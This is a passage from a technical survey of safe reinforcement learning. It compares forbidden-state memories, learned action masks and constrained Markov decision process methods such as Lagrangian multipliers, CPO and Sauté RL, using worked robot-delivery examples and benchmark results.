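Ju and colleagues compared the warning model for their four-legged robot with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On flat ground, with simulated shoves, their model missed 8.0% of falls and SafeFall missed 16.8%. On uneven ground, which their model had not been trained on, it missed 17.6% and SafeFall missed 24.8%. Their model raised more false alarms (7.4% against 1.6% on flat ground), but it gave its first warning about 0.6 seconds (30 time steps) before a fall, compared with 0.24 seconds (12 time steps) for SafeFall.

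Two design choices push their model towards false alarms. Four out of five training examples come from the buffer of unsafe experience, and the model combines five networks in a way that favours the most pessimistic ones. The figures are more useful for comparing the two predictors than as absolute rates, because Ju and colleagues also report an accuracy of only 62% on flat ground. Error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% would imply more than 90%. (Readers who look up either study should know that both call a missed danger a "false positive", since "positive" there means "classified as safe".)

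A slower check can avoid errors that a learned estimate makes. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that simulated each action's outcome allowed no violations on two navigation tasks. Agents with a filter that relied on a learned value still committed some violations, though far fewer than agents without a filter.

### Combining a table with a classifier

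Shperberg and colleagues suggest a hybrid that lets the agent take an action only if both the table and the classifier allow it. The table prevents exact repeats of stored mistakes, including those the classifier would miss, and the classifier covers new states. The hybrid still wrongly blocks every safe action that the classifier blocks, but it misses somewhat fewer dangerous ones. They did not test it in that study.

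In a fully continuous environment, the hybrid's table never finds a match, so the agent relies on the classifier alone. The hybrid is more useful if the designer makes the table coarser, for example by storing the floor cell and one of eight headings while the classifier receives the exact position and speed. Coarse cells can also block safe states, but the designer knows how large the cells are.

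Operators can also check each new version of the classifier against the stored accidents, as they would a new policy. This catches any accident the classifier no longer labels unsafe before the robot repeats it, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is right about states between the stored ones.

### Recording only the facts that mattered

Sometimes the designer can describe a state as a list of facts. Suppose the delivery robot uses ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is at the top step, faces the stairs, carries a load or has a low battery. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. If the robot falls and its entry lists all ten facts, the entry forbids driving forward only in that exact state. If being at the top step and facing the stairs were enough to cause the fall, the entry can list just those two facts. A single fall then rules out driving forward in all $2^8 = 256$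 states that share them.

Programs that solve timetables and logic puzzles use the same method, called constraint learning. Such a program fills in one value at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It records a smaller set of those values that is enough to rule out a solution. Recording the full list would not help, because the search never tries exactly that list again. Smaller sets exclude more combinations but take longer to find.

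An agent can find the relevant facts by changing them one at a time and checking whether the failure still happens. The robot would need ten trials and would fall again in the eight that change an irrelevant fact, so the method needs a simulator or a reliable model.

Testing each fact separately can also make the entry too broad. Suppose the robot falls only if it is at the top step, faces the stairs and either carries a load or is on a wet floor. In the recorded accident, it was carrying a load and the floor was wet. Removing the load alone does not prevent the fall, and neither does drying the floor alone, so the program drops both facts. The entry then covers 256 states, including 64 safe ones in which the robot has no load and the floor is dry.

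The program can avoid these false blocks by leaving each irrelevant fact changed while it tests the next. With the load already removed, drying the floor does prevent the fall, so "wet floor" stays in the entry. The entry now covers 128 states, all dangerous, but it misses the 64 dangerous states in which the robot carries a load across a dry floor. The program would need a second accident to add those.

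PR2, a planning program described in *PRP Rebooted* (2023), uses a complete model of its actions to shorten entries. In planning, a dead end is a state from which the goal can't be reached, whether or not anything harmful follows. PR2 removes facts from a dead end as long as what remains is still a dead end in a simplified problem, where actions never make a true fact false. The simplified problem is never harder than the real one, so if it has no solution, neither does the real one, and the shortened entry causes no false blocks. However, PR2 can miss real dead ends from which the simplified problem can be solved. It then works backwards from the shortened entry to a set of forbidden pairs, much like the backward calculation in the ramp example.

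In *A Rule-Based Shield*, the agent sends its recent history to an outside analyst after each collision in simulated highway traffic. The analyst, who could be a human expert, shortens this history to one or more rules. Shperberg and colleagues require that at least one rule forbid the action that caused the collision and that no rule forbid a safe action. One rear-end collision could then produce rules against all rear-end collisions, and the agent would have at most one accident for each class of mistake.

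Fewer than thirty rules were enough to prevent every collision seen in training. The agent outperformed several other methods, including ShieldPPO and a version of it adapted to continuous states. The comparison gives the rules an advantage, because the analyst contributes knowledge that the other methods lack. An analyst would also find it hard to be sure that a rule never forbids a safe action, because it covers many situations nobody has examined.

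### Learning one rule for every pair

If the designer knows the form of the rule but not its coefficients, the agent can work out the coefficients from a few attempts. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, assume that a weighted sum of known features determines whether an action is valid. They are motivated by the amount of computation an action mask can require. In civil engineering, for instance, checking whether one design change is permissible may take extensive simulations, so nobody can check every possible change in advance. An invalid action ends the episode, as lava does in LavaGrid.

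Each state-action pair has $d$ known features, written $\phi(s,a)$. The action is valid if its score

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}u^{*} = \phi_1 u_1^{*} + \phi_2 u_2^{*} + \dots + \phi_d u_d^{*}$$

is positive, and the weights $u^{*}$ are unknown. Every attempt reveals the exact score, whether or not the action was valid.

The agent keeps track of all the weight vectors that fit the scores seen so far. This set, the version space, might at first contain every vector of length 1 or less. It divides the pairs into three groups:

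- Certified valid pairs have a positive score under every vector in the set.
- Certified invalid pairs have a negative score under every vector in the set.
- For uncertified pairs, the possible scores include zero, so their validity is still open.

One attempt can certify other pairs as valid or invalid. Suppose pairs have two features, and the agent tries a pair with features (1, 0) and observes a score of 0.6. The first weight must then be 0.6, and the second must lie between −0.8 and 0.8 to keep the weight vector's length within 1. A pair with features (1, 0.5) therefore scores between 0.2 and 1.0, so it is certified valid. A pair with features (−1, 0.5) scores between −1.0 and −0.2, so it is certified invalid. A pair with features (1, 1) could score from −0.2 to 1.4, so it remains uncertified.

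Suppose the agent now takes the certified valid action (1, 0.5) and observes 0.25. The second weight must then be −0.7, so the pair (1, 1) must score −0.1. The agent has identified a forbidden pair without trying it or having an accident. None of the methods that learn only from accidents can do this with certainty.

### The limit on mistakes

An agent that never takes an action certified as invalid can make a mistake only at an uncertified state-action pair. The feature vector of that pair cannot be a linear combination of those the agent has already tried, because its score would then follow from the earlier scores and the pair would be certified. Each mistake therefore adds a linearly independent feature vector. With $d$ features, at most $d$ vectors can be linearly independent, so the agent makes at most $d$ mistakes.

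A building with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 state-action pairs, so an agent with an exact table could make up to 400 mistakes. If validity is a linear score of five known features, the agent makes at most five mistakes, even with a million states. If the designer gives every pair its own feature, $d = 400$ and the features are equivalent to the exact table.

Reboul and colleagues state the result in terms of lost reward. If an episode has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, a mistake costs at most $H$. Over $T$ episodes, their simplest algorithm loses no more than $H \min\{T, d\}$ compared with the best policy. They also prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which it loses at least

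$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\}$$

on average. In that problem, the agent starts in a room with $d-1$ actions, of which only one is valid. Each action has its own feature, and a failed attempt says nothing about which of the others is valid, so the agent can only guess. With $d = 5$ and $H = 10$, it makes 1.5 wrong guesses on average and loses 15 units of reward, between the lower limit of 10 and the upper limit of 50. The two limits differ only by a constant factor, so the worst case leaves little room for improvement.

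### Two ways to explore

The simplest algorithm is version-space optimism. Before each episode, it picks the mask that allows the highest reward among all those that fit the observations, and the agent acts as if that mask were true. The agent either earns the expected reward, and so loses nothing, or finds that it has tried an uncertified pair and learns a new direction.

Optimism about untried choices can be wasteful. In Reboul and colleagues' example, a room has many doors, one of which leads directly to the full reward of $H$. Some of the others lead to a corridor where the agent collects almost as much and can test the same choices again at the end. A wrong choice there loses the agent 1 unit of reward instead of $H$. The optimistic agent never uses the corridor, because any untried door might yield $H$ and the corridor yields at most $H-1$.

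Their second algorithm, λ-planning, uses certified valid actions to reach an uncertified pair cheaply. It gives the agent a bonus $\lambda$ for getting there and picks the smallest bonus that makes the trip look as good as the most optimistic mask. Except when exploring costs nothing, this is the same as finding the policy with the lowest ratio

$$\lambda = \min_{\pi} \frac{\text{highest value under any remaining mask} - \text{reward collected before the attempt}}{\text{probability of reaching an uncertified pair}}.$$

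The loss from each new direction is then at most the current $\lambda$ instead of $H$. In the example, once the agent finds the corridor, it keeps taking it and tests the remaining choices at the far end.

λ-planning's advantage matters less for a memory of catastrophes, because it comes from moving mistakes to places where they reduce the reward only slightly, such as the end of a delivery. A robot that falls down the stairs after handing over its document loses almost no reward, but it has still fallen. Both algorithms have the same limit of $d$ mistakes.

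### When the mask changes

Reboul and colleagues also tested whether an old mask helps the agent learn a new one. They generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. The agent knew the old weights and that the new ones lay within a distance $\rho$ of them. With 16 features and $\rho = 0.13$, both algorithms lost much less reward than without this knowledge. λ-planning also did better than version-space optimism, because the agent started with many certified actions to plan with. The advantage faded as $\rho$ grew.

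In a longer test, the mask changed slightly before each of five tasks. Each time, the agent enlarged its version space by $\rho$ in every direction, and λ-planning's lead grew from task to task. Even when Reboul and colleagues stopped the agent before it had learned every direction of the old mask, each direction it had learned reduced its later losses.

In the example with two features, enlarging the version space by 0.13 can change the score of (1, 0.5) by at most 0.145. Its score was 0.25, so it stays certified valid. The score of (1, 1) was −0.1 and can change by up to 0.184, so (1, 1) becomes uncertified again. If the agent then tries this pair and it is still invalid, the agent repeats a violation it could previously rule out.

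### Why exact scores matter

An agent that learns only whether it fell can infer far less from each attempt. Suppose the robot must stop at least some unknown distance from the edge, between 0 and 100 cm. Validity then depends on two features, the stopping distance and a constant, so the robot can find the limit from two exact scores. With yes-or-no feedback, it can find the limit to within 1 cm in seven attempts by halving the range each time, but it may fall in all seven. If it approaches from the safe side 1 cm at a time, it falls only once but may need a hundred attempts.

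Small errors in the scores can also lead to wrong certificates. Suppose the agent in the two-feature example had tried the nearly identical pairs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). It would calculate the second weight by dividing the difference between their scores by 0.01. An error of 0.001 in each score could shift that weight by 0.2, from −0.7 to −0.5. The forbidden pair (1, 1) would then appear to score about +0.1, and the agent would certify it as valid. Reboul and colleagues assume that scores contain no noise, which suits an engineering simulation better than a robot's sensors.

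The delivery robot could use the clearance between its wheels and the edge as a score. Every safe pass would provide a measurement, while a fall might show only that the clearance was negative. The features must also include everything that affects the score. If a wet floor matters but is not among them, eventually no weight vector will fit all the scores. This mismatch shows that the rule is wrong when the scores are exact, but the designer may mistake it for measurement error when they are noisy.

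## How forbidden states relate to constrained Markov decision processes

An agent that infers a rule from a few accidents is still trying to keep its total number of mistakes small. Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits the average amount of harm instead. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the ordinary decision process. The agent looks for the policy that solves

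$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots \mid \pi \,\right] \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $c_t$ the cost of the action at step $t$, and $d$ the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow several costs with a limit on each, but a single cost is enough to describe a set of forbidden states.

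### What a budget permits

Suppose entering a forbidden state costs 1 and ends the episode, and everything else costs 0. Each episode then has a total cost of either 1 or 0. Without discounting, the expected cost is simply the probability that the agent enters a forbidden state:

$$J_c(\pi) = \Pr(\text{the agent enters a forbidden state} \mid \pi).$$

Discounting distorts this probability because later accidents count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that crashes in 5% of its runs, always at step 100, would have a discounted cost of 0.018 and meet a budget of 0.02. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) also warn in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost need not limit the long-run average. The examples below omit discounting.

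With $d = 0$, the constraint excludes every policy that has any chance, however small, of entering a forbidden state. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero. If every available policy carries some risk, the problem has no solution.

When $d > 0$, the constraint limits how often the agent enters the forbidden set but doesn't prohibit entry. Known accidents can therefore recur, even when the agent has identified exactly which action causes them.

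### A shortcut worth taking 40% of the time

Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut past the stairs, which returns 10 on average, or a detour, which returns 6. The shortcut ends in a crash with probability 0.05, and the average of 10 already includes the runs that crash. The detour is safe. If the robot takes the shortcut on a share $p$ of its deliveries, then

$$J = 10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad J_c = 0.05\,p.$$

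With a budget of $d = 0.02$, the largest allowed share is $p = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4$. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut on 40% of deliveries, chosen at random, and has a return of 7.6.

A forbidden-state memory instead bans the shortcut after one crash. On average, that crash comes on the twentieth delivery, and the robot's return is 6 on every delivery after it. The table compares the results over 10,000 deliveries.

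| Rule | Deliveries by the shortcut | Average return | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Budget $d = 0.02$ | 4,000 | 7.6 | 200 |
| Ban after the first crash | about 20 | about 6.01 | 1 |
| Budget $d = 0$ | none | 6 | 0 |

Over the first 10,000 deliveries, a budget of 0.0001 would lead to 20 shortcuts and one crash on average, the same as the ban. But crashes under this budget happen at random, so the robot has a 26% chance of at least two in that period and should expect another in the next 10,000 deliveries. With the ban, the robot never crashes on the shortcut again after its first crash. It also doesn't need to know the crash probability beforehand, whereas choosing the right share of shortcuts under a budget requires an estimate of it.

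A fixed penalty cannot reproduce the 40% policy. If each crash reduces the reward by an extra $x$, the shortcut is worth $10 - 0.05x$, which equals the detour's value of 6 when $x = 80$. The robot always takes the shortcut if $x$ is below 80 and always takes the detour if $x$ is above 80. At exactly 80, every mixture is equally good, so nothing makes the robot choose 40%. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another simple problem in which no fixed weighting of the rewards leads to the policy the designer wants.

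Small errors in a penalty's weight can greatly change what an agent learns. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ignored the boundary and violated the safety constraint by a wide margin. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Finding the price of a crash

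If designers know all the probabilities and the problem is small, they can solve a CMDP exactly by linear programming. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, as a linear programme requires. In the shortcut problem, the two frequencies are 0.4 and 0.6.

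Larger problems need a learning algorithm, and the most common kind uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. The agent maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,J_c(\pi) - d\,].$$

For a given price, the best policy for the robot achieves

$$g(\lambda) = \max(10 - 0.05\lambda,\; 6) + 0.02\lambda.$$

This is 10 at a price of 0, 7.6 at 80 and 8 at 100. The lowest value, 7.6, is also the highest return within the budget. The right price is therefore the one that minimises $g$, which the algorithm can approach step by step without knowing the crash probability. After each batch of deliveries, it compares the measured cost with the budget and updates

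$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,[\,J_c(\pi) - d\,]\right).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 100, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and each batch contains 100 deliveries and measures the cost exactly. At first the robot always takes the shortcut, so its cost exceeds the budget by 0.03 and $\lambda$ rises by 3 per batch. $\lambda$ passes 80 after 27 batches, by which time the robot has crashed about 135 times. The robot then takes the detour, its cost falls to 0.02 below the budget, and $\lambda$ drops by 2 per batch until the robot switches back to the shortcut. After that, $\lambda$ moves up and down around 80, and the robot takes the shortcut in two batches out of five.

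The average is now right, but the robot never follows the 40% policy. In any one batch, its crash probability is either 5% or 0%. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this switching by adding the multiplier to the state, so the agent learns what to do at every value of the multiplier. The multiplier keeps changing after training, and they prove that the resulting sequence of actions matches the optimal policy. If the robot stopped updating the multiplier, it would go back to taking one route every time.

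### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy within the budget during training, as well as the final one. Each update has five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm estimates how small changes to the network's weights would alter expected reward and expected cost.
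3. It looks for the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within $d$. The new policy must also lie in a "trust region", which means it may differ from the old one by at most $\delta$ on average.
4. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest.
5. It checks the proposed step against the recorded data and shortens the step until the estimates hold.

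A robot that starts by taking the shortcut on 20% of deliveries would raise this share in small steps and stop at 40%. If it started at 60%, it would first reduce the share until the cost was within the budget. CPO calculates the penalty for a crash from scratch at each update, so no multiplier has to build up first.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an exact CPO update can overshoot the budget:

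$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the cost is a crash probability, which can't exceed 1, the limit is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0007.

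The measured overshoot was much smaller. In the simpler tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end but not throughout training. With the four-legged robot, for example, the method's costs looked acceptable until the robot learned to run after about 350 updates. They then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting with a very high multiplier kept costs down in two simpler tasks but could substantially reduce reward.

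### Why limits fail during training

A multiplier depends on past violations, so it always reacts late. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it to an integral controller, which corrects a machine according to the sum of its past errors. Such a controller responds slowly, overshoots and then swings back. Control engineers usually add terms for the current error and its trend, and the existing PID Lagrangian method does the same for the multiplier.

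Zhang and colleagues go further. They estimate how changes in the policy disturb the cost, correct for this, and tighten the budget gradually at the start. They trained PPO with each kind of multiplier on RacecarGoal, where a simulated car drives past hazards to reach targets. Costs exceeded the limit during 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with the PID version and 47% with their own, though results differed by around 20 percentage points between runs.

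CPO has trouble staying within the limit too. In *SteinGate*'s (2026) experiments, CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit during training. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) describes a variant called C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies within the limit. Updates then move more alongside the limit than straight towards it, so the agent stays within it for longer.

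Random variation causes errors under any of these methods. At exactly 40% shortcuts, a batch of 100 deliveries has two crashes on average. But about 13% of batches have none, which makes the policy look perfectly safe, and 32% have three or more, which makes it look over budget. Larger batches reduce this noise but take longer to collect.

Rare accidents make the problem much worse. If the limit is one crash in 10,000 deliveries, a robot exactly at the limit would have no crashes in about 99% of batches. The algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from, while an agent that remembers unsafe states could respond to the first crash. Achiam and colleagues partly address this by adding to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. This addition resembles the fear model in Intrinsic Fear, and in their experiments it generally improved compliance with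 the true limit.

### Setting the budget to zero

In the shortcut problem, a CMDP with a zero budget would eventually keep the robot off the shortcut, but only after about 85 crashes, compared with one under the memory. The multiplier would rise by 5 per batch and pass 80 after 17 batches, and the robot would then switch to the detour. It would keep taking the detour because the measured cost can't be less than zero, so the multiplier would never come down.

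In harder tasks, the same rule can make the agent useless. A neural network rarely eliminates accidents, so the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs any reward. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that performance then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

They also show how CPO can get stuck at a zero budget. Suppose a corridor leads to a room where one of two moves earns a reward and the other can cause a crash. A robot that has not yet mastered the room sometimes makes the wrong move, so entering the corridor increases its expected cost. Because CPO cannot meet the budget, it looks for the fastest way to lower cost, which never involves entering the corridor more often. The robot ends up with a safe policy that earns less than it could.

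SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments. The rest of the update can improve the reward, so the robot can learn the right move in the room without avoiding the corridor. Wagner and colleagues compared the method with ten others at a budget of zero. The table gives some results for Point Goal, a navigation task with many hazards. In the last column, an episode with any violation counts as 0.

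| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average return from safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO) | 34% | 2.2 |

Even the safest of these agents had a violation in about 12% of its episodes, and it earned a negative return. The results partly support Shperberg and colleagues' complaint that budget methods either repeat mistakes or achieve very little, but SB-TRPO did better on some tasks. For example, it earned a good return with essentially no violations when controlling a simulated hopping robot that had to obey a speed limit.

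When Wagner and colleagues loosened the other methods' budget to 15, violations on the easier tasks increased, but reward did not rise substantially. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly worsened.

### Constraints at every step

Some requirements must hold at every moment. For example, a robot that speeds through a crowded hall has broken the speed limit, even if it later slows down enough to bring its average below the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a CMDP can represent such a rule by sending the agent to a permanent failure state, with a heavy penalty, after any violation. In the shortcut problem, the penalty must be more than 80.

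Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study agents that must satisfy $g(s,a) \le 0$ at each step, where $g$ is an unknown cost. They distinguish two ways of adding up violations over a series of steps:

$$\text{soft violation} = \Big[\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big]_+, \qquad \text{hard violation} = \sum_t \big[g(s_t,a_t)\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cost alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes of one step each. The soft violation is 0 because the safe episodes cancel the unsafe ones. The hard violation is 50. A forbidden-state memory resembles the hard version in that safe behaviour elsewhere never makes up for a violation.

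Earlier methods for such constraints relied on a known safe action in every state, or a known set of safe moves. Wei and colleagues assume only that a safe action exists in every state, which rules out dead ends. Their agent must discover which actions are safe, so some violations are unavoidable.

Their algorithm estimates both the value and the cost of each action optimistically, so an action counts as safe until the data indicate otherwise. The agent then chooses

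$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; Q(s,a) - Z\,\big[\hat g(s,a)\big]_+,$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated cost and $Z$ the weight of the penalty. $Z$ grows with every violation and also has a minimum that rises from one episode to the next. It never falls after a run of safe behaviour, unlike an ordinary multiplier. The agent therefore tries doubtful actions early and becomes stricter later.

Over $K$ episodes, the total hard violation grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so a hundred times as many episodes produce about ten times as much violation, and the average per episode falls to about a tenth. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general. The total may never stop growing, whereas an exact table in a finite environment allows only a finite number of mistakes.

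The difference comes mainly from noise. In Wei and colleagues' setting, each measured cost includes random error, so one bad reading doesn't prove that an action breaks the rule. Reboul and colleagues, in their work on learning masks, assume that a single attempt shows whether an action is valid, so the agent has no reason to repeat a known violation. They criticise penalties in such cases because a penalty mixes the definite fact that an action is invalid with an uncertain estimate of reward.

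Another way to enforce a rule at every step is to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to represent these multipliers and adds a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately and reduces oscillations. Separate multipliers come closer to a forbidden-state memory than a single multiplier for a whole building, because a fall on the stairs can raise the multiplier for the stairs without affecting the one for the lift. However, a network that stores the multipliers in shared weights could lose them through later training, much as a value network loses a penalty.

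### Carrying the budget in the state

An ordinary CMDP policy does not take into account how much of the budget the agent has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $d$, and after each step it becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where dividing by the cost's discount factor $\gamma_c$ makes up for discounting. If $z$ falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward. Suppose the robot may scrape at most three door frames per delivery. It can use narrow doors while it has some budget left and choose wider ones once it has none.

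This budget applies to each episode separately. An average limit of three scrapes would allow a delivery with none to offset a delivery with six, but Sauté RL aims to rule out the delivery with six. In the shortcut problem, a limit of 0.02 permitted 200 crashes when it applied to the average. Applied to each episode, it requires the detour every time, because a single crash has a cost of 1 and the robot may take the shortcut only if it is certain not to crash.

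The penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite in theory, but in practice the designer picks a large finite number. With a penalty below about 80, the robot in the shortcut problem would still take the shortcut. The agent also needs time to learn to stay within the budget. According to *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce violations during training.

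The counter in Sauté RL resets with each episode, so it keeps no record of violations from earlier episodes. Yu and colleagues study tasks without resets and keep a running total of violations for as long as the agent runs. The agent loses reward when the total rises above zero and recovers it when the total falls. The penalty per unit of further violation grows with the total, up to a maximum. They prove that both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps under an algorithm that is practical to compute for small tables of states.

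This running total is a lasting record of how much harm the agent has done, but not of where or how. With a budget of 0.02 for the shortcut, each crash would raise the total by 0.98 and each safe delivery would lower it by 0.02. After 49 safe deliveries, the total would return to its value before the crash, and the robot could risk the shortcut again. A memory of forbidden pairs keeps the shortcut closed no matter how many safe deliveries follow.

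### Benchmark results from 2026

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven CMDP methods with ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three difficulty levels. They trained each agent with ten random seeds, for 500 million steps each time, and counted the final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last column gives the number of settings, out of 24, in which each method earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

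| Method | How it treats cost | Settings within budget | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts a more responsive multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty during violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | limits each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | switches between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |
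| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable but often earned little reward. Tomilin and colleagues measured its 96% on the finished policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted violations throughout training to get their 81% violation rate on RacecarGoal. This difference, along with the different tasks, may explain why the two figures seem hard to reconcile. The 81% figure matters more for a robot that learns in a real building.

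PPO-Sauté is designed to keep every episode within budget, but it did surprisingly badly. It met the limit in two kinds of task and otherwise behaved much like ordinary PPO. A penalty too small relative to the rewards would produce this pattern, although Tomilin and colleagues do not identify the cause. Camera images made the limits harder to meet for all the constrained methods they tested with them.

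Reported violation rates are much lower for newer methods on some tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports rates below 0.5% on CarGoal and DoggoGoal, with returns close to the best of the compared methods. On RacecarGoal, staying within the limit reduced the agent's return. These figures come from five runs per task. In CRAX, the margin of error with five runs was about 22% of the average score, so small differences in return are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

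A violation in these benchmarks usually means exceeding the budget, so an agent can enter hazards in every episode without committing one. With a budget of 25, a robot that spends 20 steps per episode in the same hazard still counts as safe. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent avoids repeating a particular accident.

### When to use a limit and when to use a ban

Budgets work well for harms that are frequent, small or unavoidable. Wagner and colleagues give battery use and wear as examples. A delivery robot will occasionally scrape a door frame, and if its memory banned each doorway after the first scrape, the robot would soon be unable to reach most offices. Frequent harms also provide enough data to estimate the average cost reliably.

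A ban fails if every option carries some risk. Suppose the detour also causes a crash once in 1,000 deliveries. The memory bans the shortcut after about 20 deliveries and the detour about 1,000 deliveries later, leaving the robot no route. A budget of zero also fails, because no policy can meet it. With a budget of 0.02, the robot takes the shortcut on 39% of its deliveries and has an expected return of 7.55.

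Bans work better for rare, serious harms with a cause that the agent can recognise. Suppose that the shortcut is dangerous only when the floor is wet, which happens on 5% of deliveries, and that a crashed run returns 0. The shortcut then returns about 10.5 on a dry floor. If the memory records "shortcut on a wet floor", the robot takes the detour only when the floor is wet and averages 10.3 with no further crashes, compared with 7.6 and 200 crashes under the budget.

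The improvement comes from including the wet floor in the state. A CMDP agent that could observe the floor would eventually find the same policy, because a shortcut that always ends in a crash earns no reward. But it would have to estimate the cost from many deliveries, whereas an agent with forbidden-state memory needs only one crash and a correct diagnosis. Without the diagnosis, the agent with the memory loses 4 units of reward on every later delivery.

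Over 10,000 deliveries, the ban avoids 199 of the 200 crashes that the 0.02 budget permits and loses about 15,900 units of reward, or about 80 per crash avoided. The robot should therefore always take the shortcut if an additional crash does less than 80 units of damage, and never take it if the damage is greater. The 40% policy makes sense only if the limit matters in itself, for example because a regulator sets it or the workshop can repair only a certain number of robots.

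Designers can also combine the two methods by using an action mask for the stairs and a budget for scraped door frames. This is safer than counting falls and scrapes toward one cost, because a robot that scraped fewer door frames could then fall more often and stay within the budget.

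## The first mistake: what safe exploration adds

A forbidden-state memory that learns only from experience needs an accident for every entry. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a landing with $k$ doors that look alike to it, and one of them opens onto the stairs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the robot tries door $i$ first. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is $1/k$ or more. In a building where that door opens onto the stairs, the robot falls with probability at least $1/k$. This is true for any rule for choosing a door, so no rule is safe in every building.

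More doors don't help if the robot needs a particular one. Suppose one door leads to the post room, one to the stairs and the rest to empty cupboards, all in random order. The robot opens doors until it finds either the post room or the stairs. Each is equally likely to come first, so half of all robots fall down the stairs, whether there are three doors or a hundred.

Staying put avoids the problem only if the robot already knows that waiting is safe, and waiting isn't safe for a drone with a draining battery. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe location (*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*). They add that even then it is impossible without some prior knowledge, for example if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

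The argument fails once the robot can tell the doors apart, but to do that it needs information from outside its own trials. This information can come from a region already known to be safe, a model of the building, a human or a simulator.

### Expanding from known-safe states

With a forbidden-state memory, the agent may take any action that has no entry. Methods that expand from a safe region instead forbid every action until there is evidence that it is safe.

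Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues developed an early version for gas turbines in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). A turbine at high power can start to hum, and heavy humming damages it. In their simplified simulation, fuel $f$ lies between 0 and 1, and the controller can change it by 0.05 per step or leave it alone. The humming $h$ is then multiplied by $2f$, subject to a small minimum, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

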